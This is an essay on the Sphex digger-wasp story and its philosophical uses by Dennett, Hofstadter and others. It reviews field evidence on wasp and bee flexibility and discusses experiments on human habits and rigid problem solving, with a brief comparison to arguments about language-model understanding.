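The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre had argued that behaviour is rational only if a relevant consideration can change it, and that rational behaviour therefore cannot be the effect of causes that operate whatever the person thinks. Dennett opposed this view but agreed that rationality requires flexibility and that no mechanism has unlimited flexibility. He used the wasp to illustrate these points. The cricket test, he wrote, "unmasks the behaviour as a tropism", meaning a fixed response to a stimulus.

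He then imagined engineers improving the wasp by adding a subroutine each time they thought of a situation that defeated her. Eventually nobody would call her behaviour tropistic, but she would still be a finite mechanism, and there would always be a situation the engineers had missed. People are finite mechanisms too, so in this stretched sense they are also tropistic. According to Dennett, this means only that people are imperfectly rational, which is hardly alarming.

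The field evidence does little to weaken this argument, because the Peckhams' wasp, which skipped the inspection visit after a few trials, could be one of the improved models. But the evidence does count against the word "unmasks". If flexible and rigid wasps are both mechanisms, the cricket test can show only that a wasp's mechanism copes badly with one situation, not whether she is a mechanism.

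By Dennett's own standard, a single failure is also a poor reason to stop treating the wasp as rational. He pointed out that a chess program given a game of checkers is as unresponsive as a stone. It is still an "intentional system", his term for anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict by assuming it is rational, because the assumption works for chess. For most of the nesting season, an observer can predict a digger wasp quite well by asking what a sensible mother would do with a cricket. An experimenter who keeps moving the cricket may be giving her a task as foreign to her as checkers is to the program.

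### Machines that cannot tell what matters

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett discussed the frame problem in artificial intelligence. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had introduced the term for a narrow difficulty in using logic to describe what an action leaves unchanged. Dennett used it for the broader problem of how an agent that knows a great many things can find the few that matter in time to act on them.

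He explained it with three imaginary robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb, and it pulls out the wagon holding the battery. It knows the bomb is on the wagon too, but fails to see that pulling out the wagon will also bring out the bomb. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. They teach a third to separate relevant implications from irrelevant ones, and it is still outside the room, listing thousands of implications to ignore, when the bomb explodes.

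People rarely have this trouble with everyday tasks. Dennett's example was a midnight snack of turkey, bread and beer. If he had learned that the turkey was poisoned or the knife too fragile to spread mayonnaise, he would have acted differently. He wrote that we assure ourselves somebody is acting intelligently by considering what they would have done if the facts had been different. He contrasted this with the Sphex wasp, who "mindlessly" repeats her burrow check "till she drops".

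No experimenter has reported a wasp that did that. Dennett's test is a good one, but digger wasps get a mixed result on it. In Baerends's experiments with altered nests, a missing larva changed the wasp's behavior at one point in her cycle but not at another, so calling her either sensitive or mindless is too simple.

Dennett was mainly interested in programs, common at the time, that relied on "scripts" or "frames", which are stored outlines of typical situations. Such a program did well as long as events followed the outline or a variation its designers had expected. Otherwise it usually could not recover, and Dennett compared its behaviour to that of insects misled by their tropisms. A designer could add a provision for each failure, but the program would keep failing in insect-like ways until it could learn from its mistakes without help. People also rely on stereotypes and make "force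 of habit" errors, but Dennett thought they have a deeper understanding to fall back on.

### Old dogs and new tricks

By 2003 Dennett was referring to the wasp only in passing. In a passage of *Freedom Evolves* that Keijzer quotes, he discussed models of how cooperation evolves, in which each organism either cooperates or cheats for its whole life. He compared such organisms to old dogs that can't learn new tricks. He wrote that the models did not oversimplify insects much, because insects' routines are "relatively rigid and tropistic (or sphexish...)".

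The evidence matters more here than it did in 1973, because Dennett was now making a factual claim about insects to defend a simplifying assumption, whereas before he was imagining a simple mechanism to make a point about complicated ones. The cricket test is poor support for that claim. The wasps in Fabre's second colony changed their behaviour within a few trials. Even if they had not, the way a wasp handles a cricket is little evidence of whether an insect can switch between cooperating and cheating. The word "relatively" makes the claim a little easier to defend, since insects may well be more rigid than dogs.

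Dennett used the story again ten years later in *Intuition Pumps and Other Thinking Tools*, a collection of 77 tools. In a review of the book, Nathaniel Goldberg lists the wasp as number 72, in the part on free will, and describes her behaviour as "seemingly intentional yet nevertheless automatic". Goldberg mentions no correction to the story, though a short review of so many tools could easily have left one out. Keijzer's history of Dennett's uses of the story stops at 2003 and records no reply to the Peckhams, Teschner or Brockmann, so it is unclear whether Dennett ever answered the evidence against it.

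### The fear of being sphexish

Dennett gave the story its most prominent place in *Elbow Room* (1984), his book on free will. There he quoted Wooldridge in full and borrowed Hofstadter's word, which stands for repeating a routine without noticing, to describe a common fear about free will. People worry that they are like the wasp and that their own routines are merely harder to see. The philosopher Richard Double took "Fear of Sphexishness" as the title of an article in the journal *Analysis* in 1988. Written out as an argument, the fear runs roughly like this:

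1. Physical causes produce everything the wasp does.
2. The wasp is trapped in her routine.
3. Physical causes produce everything we do.
4. So we are trapped in our routines too.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that the wasp is trapped *because* her behaviour has physical causes, and Brockmann's first test is good evidence against that premise. Twelve great golden diggers repeated the visit throughout, and ten broke the routine. Physical causes presumably produced the behaviour of all 22, so having such causes cannot explain why twelve of them stayed in the loop. A better explanation would identify what their behaviour was responding to. Perhaps the persistent wasps kept no record of having just been in the burrow, or kept one that had no effect on what they did next.

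In his 1973 reply, Dennett took up the saying that you can argue with a reason but not with a chain of causes. He called this false if it means that an argument cannot affect a causal chain. An argument will not divert a cannonball, but it sets air in motion, which moves an eardrum and has effects deep in the listener's brain. If a woman cancels a trip because a friend tells her the bridge is closed, the friend's words both caused her to cancel and gave her a good reason to. Dennett contrasted this with creeping up behind somebody and yelling "flinch, please!" The person will flinch, but not in order to comply. Both responses have causes, but only the woman's depends on what the words mean and would probably have been different if they had meant something else.

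Someone who still feels the fear might point out that Dennett conceded that the engineers' improvements would leave the fundamental nature of the wasp's control system unchanged and that it would "just be more complex". On this view, people can do more than the wasp can, but their control systems still confine them.

The degree of limitation matters, though. Being trapped usually means being unable to do something one wants or needs to do, so the wasp is trapped if she would be better off pulling the cricket in. A person who can notice a bad habit, ask for advice and try something else is much less trapped. That person will still have limits they never discover, but so would any finite being, whether or not its behaviour had physical causes.

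One can draw a harder objection from Malcolm's essay. He imagined a boy running after a ball while a technician controls the boy's movements by altering his nervous system. An onlooker could not tell whether the boy was running to get the ball or because the technician made him. Dennett's answer is that if the ball rolled under a hedge, the boy would change course only if the technician chose to make him, so the boy is not responding to the ball.

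But suppose the technician adjusted the boy's brain only once, years ago, so that he would grow up to love chasing balls. He now responds to the ball, and he stops if somebody warns him about a car. He passes every test of responding to reasons, yet many people would still feel that something was wrong, because somebody else chose what he wants. Dennett could reply that parents and schools also shape what children want, and that nobody chooses their own starting point. That is true, but it may only mean that the same worry applies to everyone.

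Dennett's reply is therefore convincing against the fear that the wasp story arouses, that we are too rigid to see what we should do. It is less convincing against the fear that our aims are not really our own. The story has little to do with that second fear, because people pity the wasp for seeming so bad at feeding her young, not for wanting to feed them.

### When a person counts as sphexish

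Human examples are easy to find. In *Wasps on Autopilot*, a popular retelling that takes Wooldridge's story as fact, Katharine Merow (2013) describes washing her hands while thinking about something else. She took soap from one dispenser, moved to a cleaner basin and mindlessly took a second squirt she did not need. But she noticed at once, after a single repetition, whereas the wasp in Wooldridge's story repeats its routine forty times.

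In *Sphexishness and Capability*, Christopher von Bülow (2004), a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, tried to define what a more serious case would be. He treats sphexishness as repeatedly making the same mistake. Repetition alone is not a mistake, since people breathe all day and go to bed every night. Some failures are also uninteresting, and nobody blames a wasp for lacking X-ray eyes. Her failure with the cricket seems stupid only because she regularly pulls crickets into burrows.

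To explain this, von Bülow distinguishes two kinds of capability. A creature is *practically* capable of doing something in a certain kind of situation if it would do it in at least some situations of that kind. It is *technically* capable if it would do it in at least some of them given a different picture of its situation, provided it can form such a picture in some circumstances. He speaks of practical and technical "ease" when the creature would succeed in most or all cases.

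His example is Otto, who is in love with Anna but can't bring himself to phone her and say so. The call is technically easy for Otto, who knows how to dial and how to speak, but practically very hard. He would call if he were sure that she loved him too.

A person is sphexish, in von Bülow's sense, if all of these conditions hold:

- She has a settled disposition to act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation.
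- Some other action would generally serve her better there, and it is technically easy for her.
- She has a way of learning to switch to it that is worth the trouble and is technically easy for her after repeated failures.
- In practice, she is incapable of learning this even after failing repeatedly.

The third condition excludes the wasp that gave the word its meaning. Von Bülow calls her sphexishness "boring" because he assumes that she has no way of learning from her failures in the cricket test. He calls human sphexishness "interesting" because people who could learn somehow don't.

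The field evidence makes the wasp harder to classify. The Peckhams' wasp skipped the visit on three of seventeen trials over three days. If those trials were typical of her, she was practically capable of pulling the grasshopper straight in, though not practically easily. It is doubtful that she also learned anything, since she went back to the visit each morning. Von Bülow also assumes that pulling the prey straight in would be better for the wasp. If Brockmann is right that the visit helps to stop prey from jamming in the tunnel, even the second condition may fail.

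The definition also differs from Hofstadter's in not requiring a failure to notice. A smoker who knows what she is doing and regrets it every time can qualify. This makes the definition more useful for thinking about people, who often recognise their bad habits, but the behaviour it covers can be less like what made the wasp seem mindless.

Technical capability is also very easy to have. Von Bülow counts pain and craving as parts of a person's picture of her situation, so he concludes that cutting off his own finger would be technically easy if he had a good knife. He would only have to feel no pain and mistake the finger for a twig. This notion rules out little that a body can physically do, so most of the restriction has to come from the condition about learning.

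Von Bülow thinks that people who are able to learn sometimes fail to because certain beliefs keep them from discovering their mistake. One of his examples, from an earlier draft called *Human Sphexishness*, is a horse that receives an electric shock through the floor shortly after a bell rings. It learns to lift its hoof at the sound. When the shocks stop, the horse keeps lifting its hoof, so it never finds out that the floor is safe. People can also misread the evidence they do get. A man who is convinced that others dislike him for his ugly nose will blame his nose whenever somebody is rude to him.

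The horse shows well how a habit can prevent its own correction, but it is less clearly making a mistake. Lifting a hoof takes very little effort, a shock hurts, and the horse has no way of knowing that the experimenter has switched off the current. A wasp that always goes into her burrow before pulling in her prey is in a similar position, since she never sees what happens if she doesn't.

### Luchins's water jars

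These examples are mostly invented or anecdotal. A better test of human rigidity would compare people who have practised a routine with similar people who have not, on a problem both groups should be able to solve. The psychologist Abraham Luchins published such an experiment in 1942, in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*.

Luchins asked people to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars, A, B and C. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units and the target was 100. The solution is to fill B, pour from it into A once and into C twice, and keep what is left, which is B − A − 2C, or 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Participants solved five problems in a row that fit this formula, then moved on to problems with a shorter solution.

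| Jars A, B, C | Target | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 (practice) | 100 | 100 | None |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 15, 39, 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |
| 18, 48, 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| 14, 36, 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

The problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units is the critical one, because the practised formula gives the wrong answer. The correct solution only requires filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units.

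In the figures textbooks usually give, 83 percent of the people who had practised used the long formula on the two problems before the critical one, and 64 percent found no solution to the critical problem. In a control group that had skipped the practice, fewer than 1 percent used the long formula on the problems that allowed it, and only 5 percent failed the critical problem.

Using the long formula for 23, 49 and 3 is not much of a mistake. It gives the right answer, and reusing a method that has just worked five times saves the effort of looking for another. A person with a hundred such problems to solve might sensibly do the same. The failures on the critical problem are more serious. The control group's results are evidence that people were capable of solving it, and much better evidence than imagining what they might do under some illusion.

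The formula works again on the last two problems, and 79 percent of the practised group used it there. Since 36 percent had solved the critical problem, at least 15 percent of the group must have found a simple solution and then gone straight back to the long one, much as the Peckhams' wasp returned to its routine after breaking it.

But the people who failed differed somewhat from the wasp Hofstadter described. They could see that they had not got 25 units, and they presumably knew they were stuck, though they probably did not notice that five successes had narrowed the solutions they were considering. They also failed this problem only once, within a limited time, so the experiment does not show that they would have kept failing. Von Bülow's definition requires a person to be incapable of learning even after repeated failures, so by that definition most of them may not have been sphexish.

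Luchins also had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the practice problems. The words contain no information about the jars, so they could help only by prompting people to look again. More than half of those participants then switched to the shorter solutions, and the rest kept using the long formula.

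## The correction of 2013 and later work on insect minds

Dennett, Hofstadter and most later philosophers relied on Wooldridge's passage for the facts about the wasp. Keijzer, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, checked it by tracing the story back to Fabre and following the later field experiments up to Brockmann's. In his 2013 paper, he concludes that the findings had been "equivocal from the very start". According to Keijzer, no scientist who investigated the question in the previous hundred years would have called wasp behaviour completely fixed or completely variable.

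The evidence supports this verdict. But Keijzer ends by telling people that they need not stay stuck in a loop "when wasps don't", and some wasps do stay stuck. In Brockmann's first test, slightly more wasps repeated the visit throughout than broke the routine.

### Repeating the story

In August 2009, Keijzer searched the web for pages that mentioned *Sphex* together with Dennett or Hofstadter, and found 967. Wikipedia's article on digger wasps described the wasp as never able to escape her programmed sequence, and many other sites had the same text. The count shows that the story was popular, but not how many people believed it or based an argument on it.

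Keijzer's quotations from philosophers are better evidence. Kim Sterelny wrote in 1990 that *Sphex* "has a single, invariable behaviour pattern". Achim Stephan wrote in 1999 that the wasps in the test do not remember and that "there is no learning". In a 2003 book about Dennett, Elton wrote that an experimenter who moves the cricket can catch out "all Sphex wasps". Ruth Millikan and Peter Carruthers were more careful and wrote only about what the wasp seems not to understand, which for Carruthers included what each step contributes.

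The field evidence shows that Sterelny's claim is false, even of the species Fabre tested. Elton's is close to the truth if being caught out means going below once or twice more than necessary, as wasps in Fabre's flexible colony also did, but false if it means never escaping the routine. Millikan and Carruthers may still be right, but they need other evidence, because they can no longer cite the wasp's endless repetition as a fact about the species.

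In 2007, Newen and Bartels used the wasp to illustrate the difference between cognitive and noncognitive information. Keijzer had already questioned the example in a 2001 book. They cited the book in a footnote but kept the example, on the grounds that "the general idea is clear enough". This defence is reasonable, because an illustration does not have to be true to make a distinction clear. But an invented animal would have worked just as well, without giving readers a false belief about a real one.

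It is hard to tell whether the 2013 paper changed how people tell the story. Dennett's *Intuition Pumps* and Merow's popular article both used the story that same year, probably too early to show any effect. Critical versions have appeared since, in which the wasp illustrates how easily people underestimate insects, but a few examples cannot establish a trend. Establishing one would require counting retellings before and after 2013 and sorting them by whether they mention the flexible wasps.

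### Why the story appeals to people

Keijzer offered two hypotheses for why the story lasted so long. The first is that it suited people with opposite theories of the mind, so neither side had much reason to look for faults in it. Fabre cited the wasp's failure as evidence that insect instinct is separate from human reason. Wooldridge and Dennett used the same failure to argue that a mechanism can produce what looks like intelligence, in people as well as in wasps.

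This helps to explain why so few people checked the story. It explains less well why the flexible wasps disappeared from later accounts, because someone who thinks that minds are mechanisms can accept that a wasp changes her behaviour on the fifth trial. Fabre reported the flexible colony himself, though he had the most to gain from a rigid wasp. Writers may often have copied Wooldridge's passage simply because it is short and vivid and names nobody to look up.

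Keijzer's second explanation is psychological. People sort what they see into agents and objects quickly and without deliberate thought. He suggests that the wasp at first seems to be an agent, and that this impression vanishes when the experimenter gains complete control over her.

For the effect of control, Keijzer relies on an experiment in Barrett and Johnson's *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects* (2003). Earlier research had found that people often attribute beliefs and desires to shapes on a flat display if the shapes move in ways that inertia alone would not produce. Barrett and Johnson used a tangible, interactive set-up. Keijzer reports that movements that usually made objects seem alive stopped doing so when participants could start the display themselves.

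The experiment supports the general idea that control can weaken an impression of agency, but its participants controlled the objects themselves, whereas a reader of the wasp story only learns that somebody else moved a cricket. Even the experimenter in the story does not directly control the wasp's movements. Fabre, who moved the cricket, wrote that the wasp's persistence had "vanquished" his own, which does not suggest that he felt in control of her.

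A later study tested something closer to the reader's position. Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, asked people to read about an imaginary humanoid machine and rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it probably had a conscious mental life. In the first of their three studies, which had 151 participants, each person read one of four descriptions:

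| Description of the humanoid | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Scientists can predict its behaviour and often steer it | 3.22 |
| Scientists cannot predict or steer it | 3.72 |
| Given the same inputs again, it always does the same thing | 2.54 |
| Given the same inputs again, it may do something different | 4.17 |

The first two ratings did not differ significantly, while the difference between the last two was large and clear. A further study with 300 participants again found no significant effect of control on ratings of consciousness, but it found small effects on ratings of free will and of deliberation and choice, which are closer to what Keijzer means by agency. This gives his explanation some support, but in these studies, doing the same thing every time affected the ratings more than being under somebody's control.

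That fits other research on how people recognise agents. According to a summary in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, people treat an unfamiliar object as an agent if its behaviour varies and responds to its surroundings, for instance by steering around an obstacle to reach a target. It is not enough for the object to move on its own. A wasp that searches for her cricket and fetches it back easily meets this standard. But after forty identical rounds her behaviour no longer seems to vary, and that alone might make her look like a machine.

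Teschner saw caterpillars slide away from nests on sandy slopes without anybody touching them. Psychologists could separate the two explanations by telling some readers that a wasp's caterpillar slid away forty times, and others that a man moved it forty times. If control is what matters, only the second group should find the wasp mindless.

### Two wasps in one burrow

Some research outside the cricket test does suggest that a simple rule governs what a digger wasp does. In 1980 Richard Dawkins and Brockmann published *Do digger wasps commit the Concorde fallacy?* The fallacy is the mistake of continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. It is named after the supersonic airliner that the British and French governments kept funding after its commercial prospects had faded.

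They studied the great golden digger, the species Brockmann also used for the cricket test. Two females occasionally stock the same burrow with katydids (bush-crickets) and usually end up fighting over it. The fight lasts until one wasp flees and leaves the other with the burrow and everything in it, according to a later description by Dawkins quoted in an article from the economics foundation FEE.

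If two wasps fight over a burrow that holds five katydids, two caught by one wasp and three by the other, the winner gets all five, so both should fight equally hard. But *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* (Fagerström, 1982) summarises the finding that the wasp that has invested least is the most likely to give up. Each wasp seems to value the burrow by what she has put into it and not by what it contains.

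Fagerström objected to calling this a fallacy, and there are at least two ways to defend the wasps. One is that a wasp may be unable to tell how many katydids her rival has brought. If rivals bring *m* on average, a wasp that has brought *n* should expect the burrow to hold *n* + *m*, so one that brought three should expect one more katydid than one that brought two. Given what she knows, it makes sense to fight harder for a burrow she has stocked more heavily. Such a limitation is plausible because Baerends's *Ammophila* could assess a nest's contents on some visits but ignored them while delivering prey, although his wasps belonged to another genus.

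The other defence rests on trade-offs over an animal's lifetime, which Coleman and Gross (1992) consider important for understanding biology. Hunting uses time and energy that a wasp could have put into later nests. A wasp that has already used more may have fewer later nests to save herself for, which makes the present burrow worth more to her. The principle is sound, but catching one extra katydid seems to take too little time and energy to make much difference.

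The finding is useful because it concerns something wasps do without an experimenter interfering. How long a wasp persists depends on what she has done before, so the finding does not show that her behaviour is fixed. It suggests that she uses one convenient quantity where a better-informed animal would use another. The pattern alone does not prove this, because good hunters might also be good fighters and win for that reason.

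### A memory for nests

The evidence is against Stephan's claim that the wasps do not remember. Baerends had shown in 1941 that a single inspection can affect how much food a wasp brings for the rest of the day and beyond. In 2025 Jeremy Field and colleagues published a study of the same kind of *Ammophila* on a heath in Surrey. According to the abstract, reprinted in the Neuroscience News article *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, the wasps remembered the locations of up to nine nests and fed their young in order of age, without having to inspect them all again first.

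The mothers rarely mistook another female's nest for their own. The University of Exeter, where Field works, reports that this happened in only 1.5 percent of 1,293 deliveries, or about 19. The nests lie in nearly bare sand, often among hundreds belonging to other wasps. If a mother finds a larva dead, she lays a new egg and moves that nest to the back of the feeding queue. Mothers were more likely to feed their young out of order when they had more young or when a death had changed the sequence.

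Field's team also tested whether mothers take account of how much food they have already given. They swapped the first caterpillar for a larger one while the mother was preparing her burrow. She then waited longer before bringing more food and used the time to start other offspring. In the university's announcement, Field says that wasps can remember what they fed their young, but according to the abstract, the mothers here went back and checked what the larva needed instead of relying on memory. The researchers suggest that mothers rely on memory when opening a nest would expose the young to parasites, and check again when the risk is lower.

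The study is strong evidence of memory but much weaker evidence of understanding. Field says that nobody yet knows how the wasps do it. A fairly simple process might produce the same feeding order. If the memory of each nest fades with time, a wasp could always choose the nest she remembers most faintly. She would then feed the oldest larva first, and a nest with a new egg would automatically come last. Several similar memories would also be easy to confuse, which would explain why mothers with more nests make more mistakes. This is speculation, but a wasp could keep a good schedule this way without knowing that her larvae might starve.

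It is also unclear how far the result extends to other digger wasps. According to Rosenheim et al. (2025), mothers are known to feed a growing larva over several visits in only a handful of *Ammophila* species. In most species, the mother brings all the food in one period, usually before the egg hatches, so she has less need to remember how several larvae are doing.

### Offering a wasp a free caterpillar

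A field experiment published in November 2026 comes closer to the cricket test because it examines what changes when a wasp enters her nest. For *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, Cintia Oi and colleagues marked *Ammophila* of the same species on two heaths in Dorset and offered paralysed caterpillars to 277 of them at the burrow entrance, before or after each stage of nesting.

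| Stage | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Digging a new nest | 0 of 93 | 30 of 33 |
| Laying an egg | 7 of 12 | 29 of 30 |
| Inspecting the nest without prey | 3 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| Bringing more food | 19 of 33 | 25 of 26 |

Most wasps ignored the free caterpillar or dumped it about 10 centimetres away before they had inspected the nest, but most took it after an inspection, which often lasted less than a minute. The researchers conclude that whether a wasp accepts prey depends on what she learns inside, and they describe her responses overall as both fixed and flexible.

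But a wasp that follows a chain of steps would behave in much the same way. If finishing the inspection switches on the next step, she will refuse a caterpillar before the visit and accept it afterwards, whatever she finds in the nest. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to change the contents of the nest. Baerends had done that, and his wasps stopped bringing food when the larva was missing. Although the new experiment would not be enough alone, the two together are good evidence that the wasp uses information from the inspection.

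Like Baerends's results, these figures concern the separate visit without prey, not the trip in the cricket test.

The team also measured gene activity in the brains of 34 wasps. Those that had just inspected a nest differed most from the rest, with more activity in genes that other research links to learning, memory and cognition. Only four wasps were in this group, so the result needs repeating. Gene activity is also only indirect evidence of what a wasp has worked out.

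### Learning tasks that nature does not set

Natural selection may have made digger wasps good at remembering nests, but a wasp still has to learn each site for herself. The review *An 'instinct for learning'* describes how Niko Tinbergen put a ring of pinecones around a wasp's nest and moved the ring after she had left. When she returned, she searched in relation to the pinecones. They misled her only because she had learned them as landmarks before they were moved.

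Unnatural tasks are a better test of how far an insect can go beyond the problems its ancestors faced. D'Adamo and Lozada (2011), in *Cognitive Plasticity in Foraging Vespula germanica Wasps*, trained social wasps to associate two patterns of stripes, running in different directions, with the places where they found food. The wasps carried their choice over to a new pattern that kept one of the directions but differed in other ways, such as the width of the stripes. They had therefore learned something more general than one exact image, but recognising a direction does not require understanding why it leads to food.

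An experiment with bumblebees bears more directly on understanding. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (2017), Olli Loukola and colleagues rewarded bees with sugar water for moving a small ball to a target. Some bees first watched a trained bee, which always moved the ball furthest from the target because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. When all three balls were free, the observers usually moved the nearest one, even if it was a different colour from the ball they had seen moved.

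A bee that only copied the movement would have fetched the far ball. These bees seem to have learned what the result should be and reached it by a shorter route, which is part of what people mean by understanding a task. A simpler explanation is that they headed for the place where they expected food and used the first ball they met there. Even under that explanation, they had to move the ball to the target, so they had learned more than where to go.

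Bumblebees also have clear limits. Alice Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave them a box that opened only if they pushed two tabs in the right order. No bee solved it without help, even in colonies that had the box for 24 days. The researchers then trained some bees by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. Five of the 15 bees that worked alongside these demonstrators learned the whole sequence, although they never got a reward for the first step. They may have understood that the first push makes the second one possible, or they may have picked up a two-part habit from another bee. It would help to test them on a box that doesn't need the first push, because a bee that understood what the push was for should soon stop making it.

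## The argument from rigid behaviour to mindlessness

The test suggested for the bees assumes that an animal that understands what an action is for will stop doing it once it becomes pointless. People who conclude from the cricket test that the wasp is mindless make the same assumption. Their reasoning, the rigidity argument, runs like this:

1. The wasp keeps repeating the inspection visit when it no longer serves its purpose.
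2. If she understood the purpose, she would change course.
3. So she does not understand what she is doing.

The same argument applies to a person or a computer program that gets stuck. Many people also go further and conclude from this one failure that the wasp has no mind at all.

In *On Being Simple Minded*, Carruthers uses the argument but does not take the further step. He adds the example of an Australian digger wasp that builds a tower over her burrow and finishes it with a bell, which is too smooth inside for a smaller parasitic wasp to get in. If somebody buries the tower while she is building it, she keeps building until it is high enough, but if they bury it after she has started the bell, she takes no notice, and the bell ends up half on the ground, where it is useless.

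Carruthers explains such behaviour as a chain of innate steps that requires no idea of the overall goal. But he argues in the same paper that ants and bees do have minds, meaning beliefs and desires that combine to produce behaviour. A honeybee that has learned where nectar lies can use that information to fly there when she wants nectar and to fly home when she wants the hive. Creatures with beliefs and desires can also have fixed routines, as people do when they sneeze, cough or make much the same face in disgust. Even if the wasp's inspection visit were equally fixed, we could infer little from it about the rest of her behaviour.

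Critics of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often argue in a similar way. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the "robustness strategy". On this strategy, a model that has a capability should succeed at every type of task for which that capability is enough, so failure at one type should make us less confident that the model has it. They compare this to the reasoning of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anybody else's. The tutor would reasonably wonder whether the student had memorised the answers.

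This version of the argument only lowers our confidence that a system understands. How far it does so depends on how likely the system would be to fail if it understood and how likely it would be to fail if it didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wasp that understood the visit would still repeat it throughout a test 30 percent of the time, and a wasp that didn't would do so 90 percent of the time. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance that a persistent wasp understands at 25 percent. But if a wasp that understood would repeat the visit 80 percent of the time, the chance is 47 percent, and the test has barely changed the odds. Most objections to the rigidity argument are reasons to think that a system that understands would be likely to fail anyway.

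### When the repeated action still has a use

The wasp may still have a reason to go into her burrow after someone moves the cricket. Field evidence suggests that in some species the visit lets her turn round or keeps the prey from getting stuck.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they try to tell an animal's habits from its goal-directed actions. They usually make the reward less attractive and see whether the animal keeps working for it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured drink. Before one test they could drink that flavour freely for 45 minutes, and before another they had a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had been earning, so the value of the drink still affected what they did. Longer training can change this. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual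 and the Goal-Directed Processes* describes experiments in which heavily trained animals kept responding after the reward had lost its value, but *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points to many others in which even extensive training did not produce a habit.

The method works only if the reward has lost its value for the individual being tested. In some earlier studies, people earned snacks by pressing keys, then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Many kept pressing for it, and two research teams concluded that even one day of training had produced habits. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of these people still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. The researchers used money instead, and after the training they turned one of the two rewards into a loss.

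Of the 107 students in the analysis, 71 clearly adjusted to the change and 36 adjusted much less. The less responsive group rated the losing outcome as more pleasant than the others, which suggests that some of them had misunderstood the instructions. The correlation between the ratings and the behaviour was a modest 0.32, so misunderstanding probably does not explain every case, but the researchers found a similar link when they reanalysed the two snack studies. Some of the people who seemed to act out of habit were probably pursuing a goal that the experimenters thought they had removed.

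An ingenious person can imagine a use for almost any repetition, so this objection needs a proposed use that makes a measurable difference, such as fewer jammed crickets. Some cases are harder to explain this way than the cricket test. A bell on the ground cannot keep a parasite out, and nobody has suggested what Fabre's wasps gained by sealing empty nests.

### Tests far from ordinary life

An animal may understand its ordinary circumstances well and still do badly in very strange ones, and the cricket test is very strange for a wasp. For example, a driver who knows what traffic lights are for may wait several minutes at one stuck on red.

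In ordinary circumstances, a wasp that understood her work would behave the same way as one that followed a chain of steps, because natural selection has fitted the steps to those circumstances. An observer can tell the two apart only when the next step in the routine differs from the sensible thing to do, which mostly happens in unusual circumstances. So the cricket test can't be dismissed as evidence against the wasp just because it is artificial.

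The experimenter should change whether the action serves its purpose, but in a way the animal can perceive and respond to, so a stranger test is not necessarily a better one. The cricket test partly meets this condition, because the wasp can find her cricket and is strong enough to drag it in. It is less clear that she could detect any sign that the next visit is unnecessary.

People who test language models have the opposite worry, that a problem may be too familiar. If a model has seen a puzzle in training, it may still be able to use the memorised answer when the characters' names are changed. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear standard for how new a problem must be, and that people also depend on previous exposure and familiar wording when they take tests. But a completely unfamiliar problem may demand several other abilities besides the one being tested.

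### Knowing without doing

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what somebody does with it on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of native English speakers who sometimes say "swimmed" although they know the right form. Babies may likewise drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they don't know that things fall. They stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface, and Firestone takes this as evidence that they already know about falling.

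People also sometimes seem to know the right rule but keep following the wrong one. Garcia and Dick (2013), in *Stuck in the moment*, asked 62 children aged three to five to sort picture cards by colour and then by shape, or the other way round. The experimenter told them the new rule and repeated it throughout. All the children answered questions about the rules correctly, but 29 failed to sort by the new one. Most children sorted either every card correctly or none. When the researchers came back a week or a month later and gave the second rule again, 20 of the 29 still failed.

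If these children understood the new rule, the premise that understanding leads to a change of course is false. But the questions may have been easier than the sorting. "Where do the dogs go?" does not mention colour, whereas a child sorting a yellow dog has to ignore its colour. *Why do children perseverate when they seem to know better* cites an experiment by Munakata and Yerys in which the questions mentioned both features, and the gap between the children's answers and their sorting disappeared. The children may have grasped the new rule well enough to answer an easy question but not to sort a card that also fitted the old rule, in which case their failure to switch would be evidence of how well they understood it.

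Adults provide a clearer example. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which one group practised matching four signals to four keys for 4,000 trials over four days. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the signals. When people had to respond very quickly, this group pressed the old keys more often than a group that had barely practised. With more than 600 milliseconds to respond, the groups did not differ. The practised group had learned the new keys but needed time to use them. The effect of time pressure on old habits seems to depend on the test, however, since *Does time pressure reveal habits?* reports different results for swapping the responses and for devaluing the reward.

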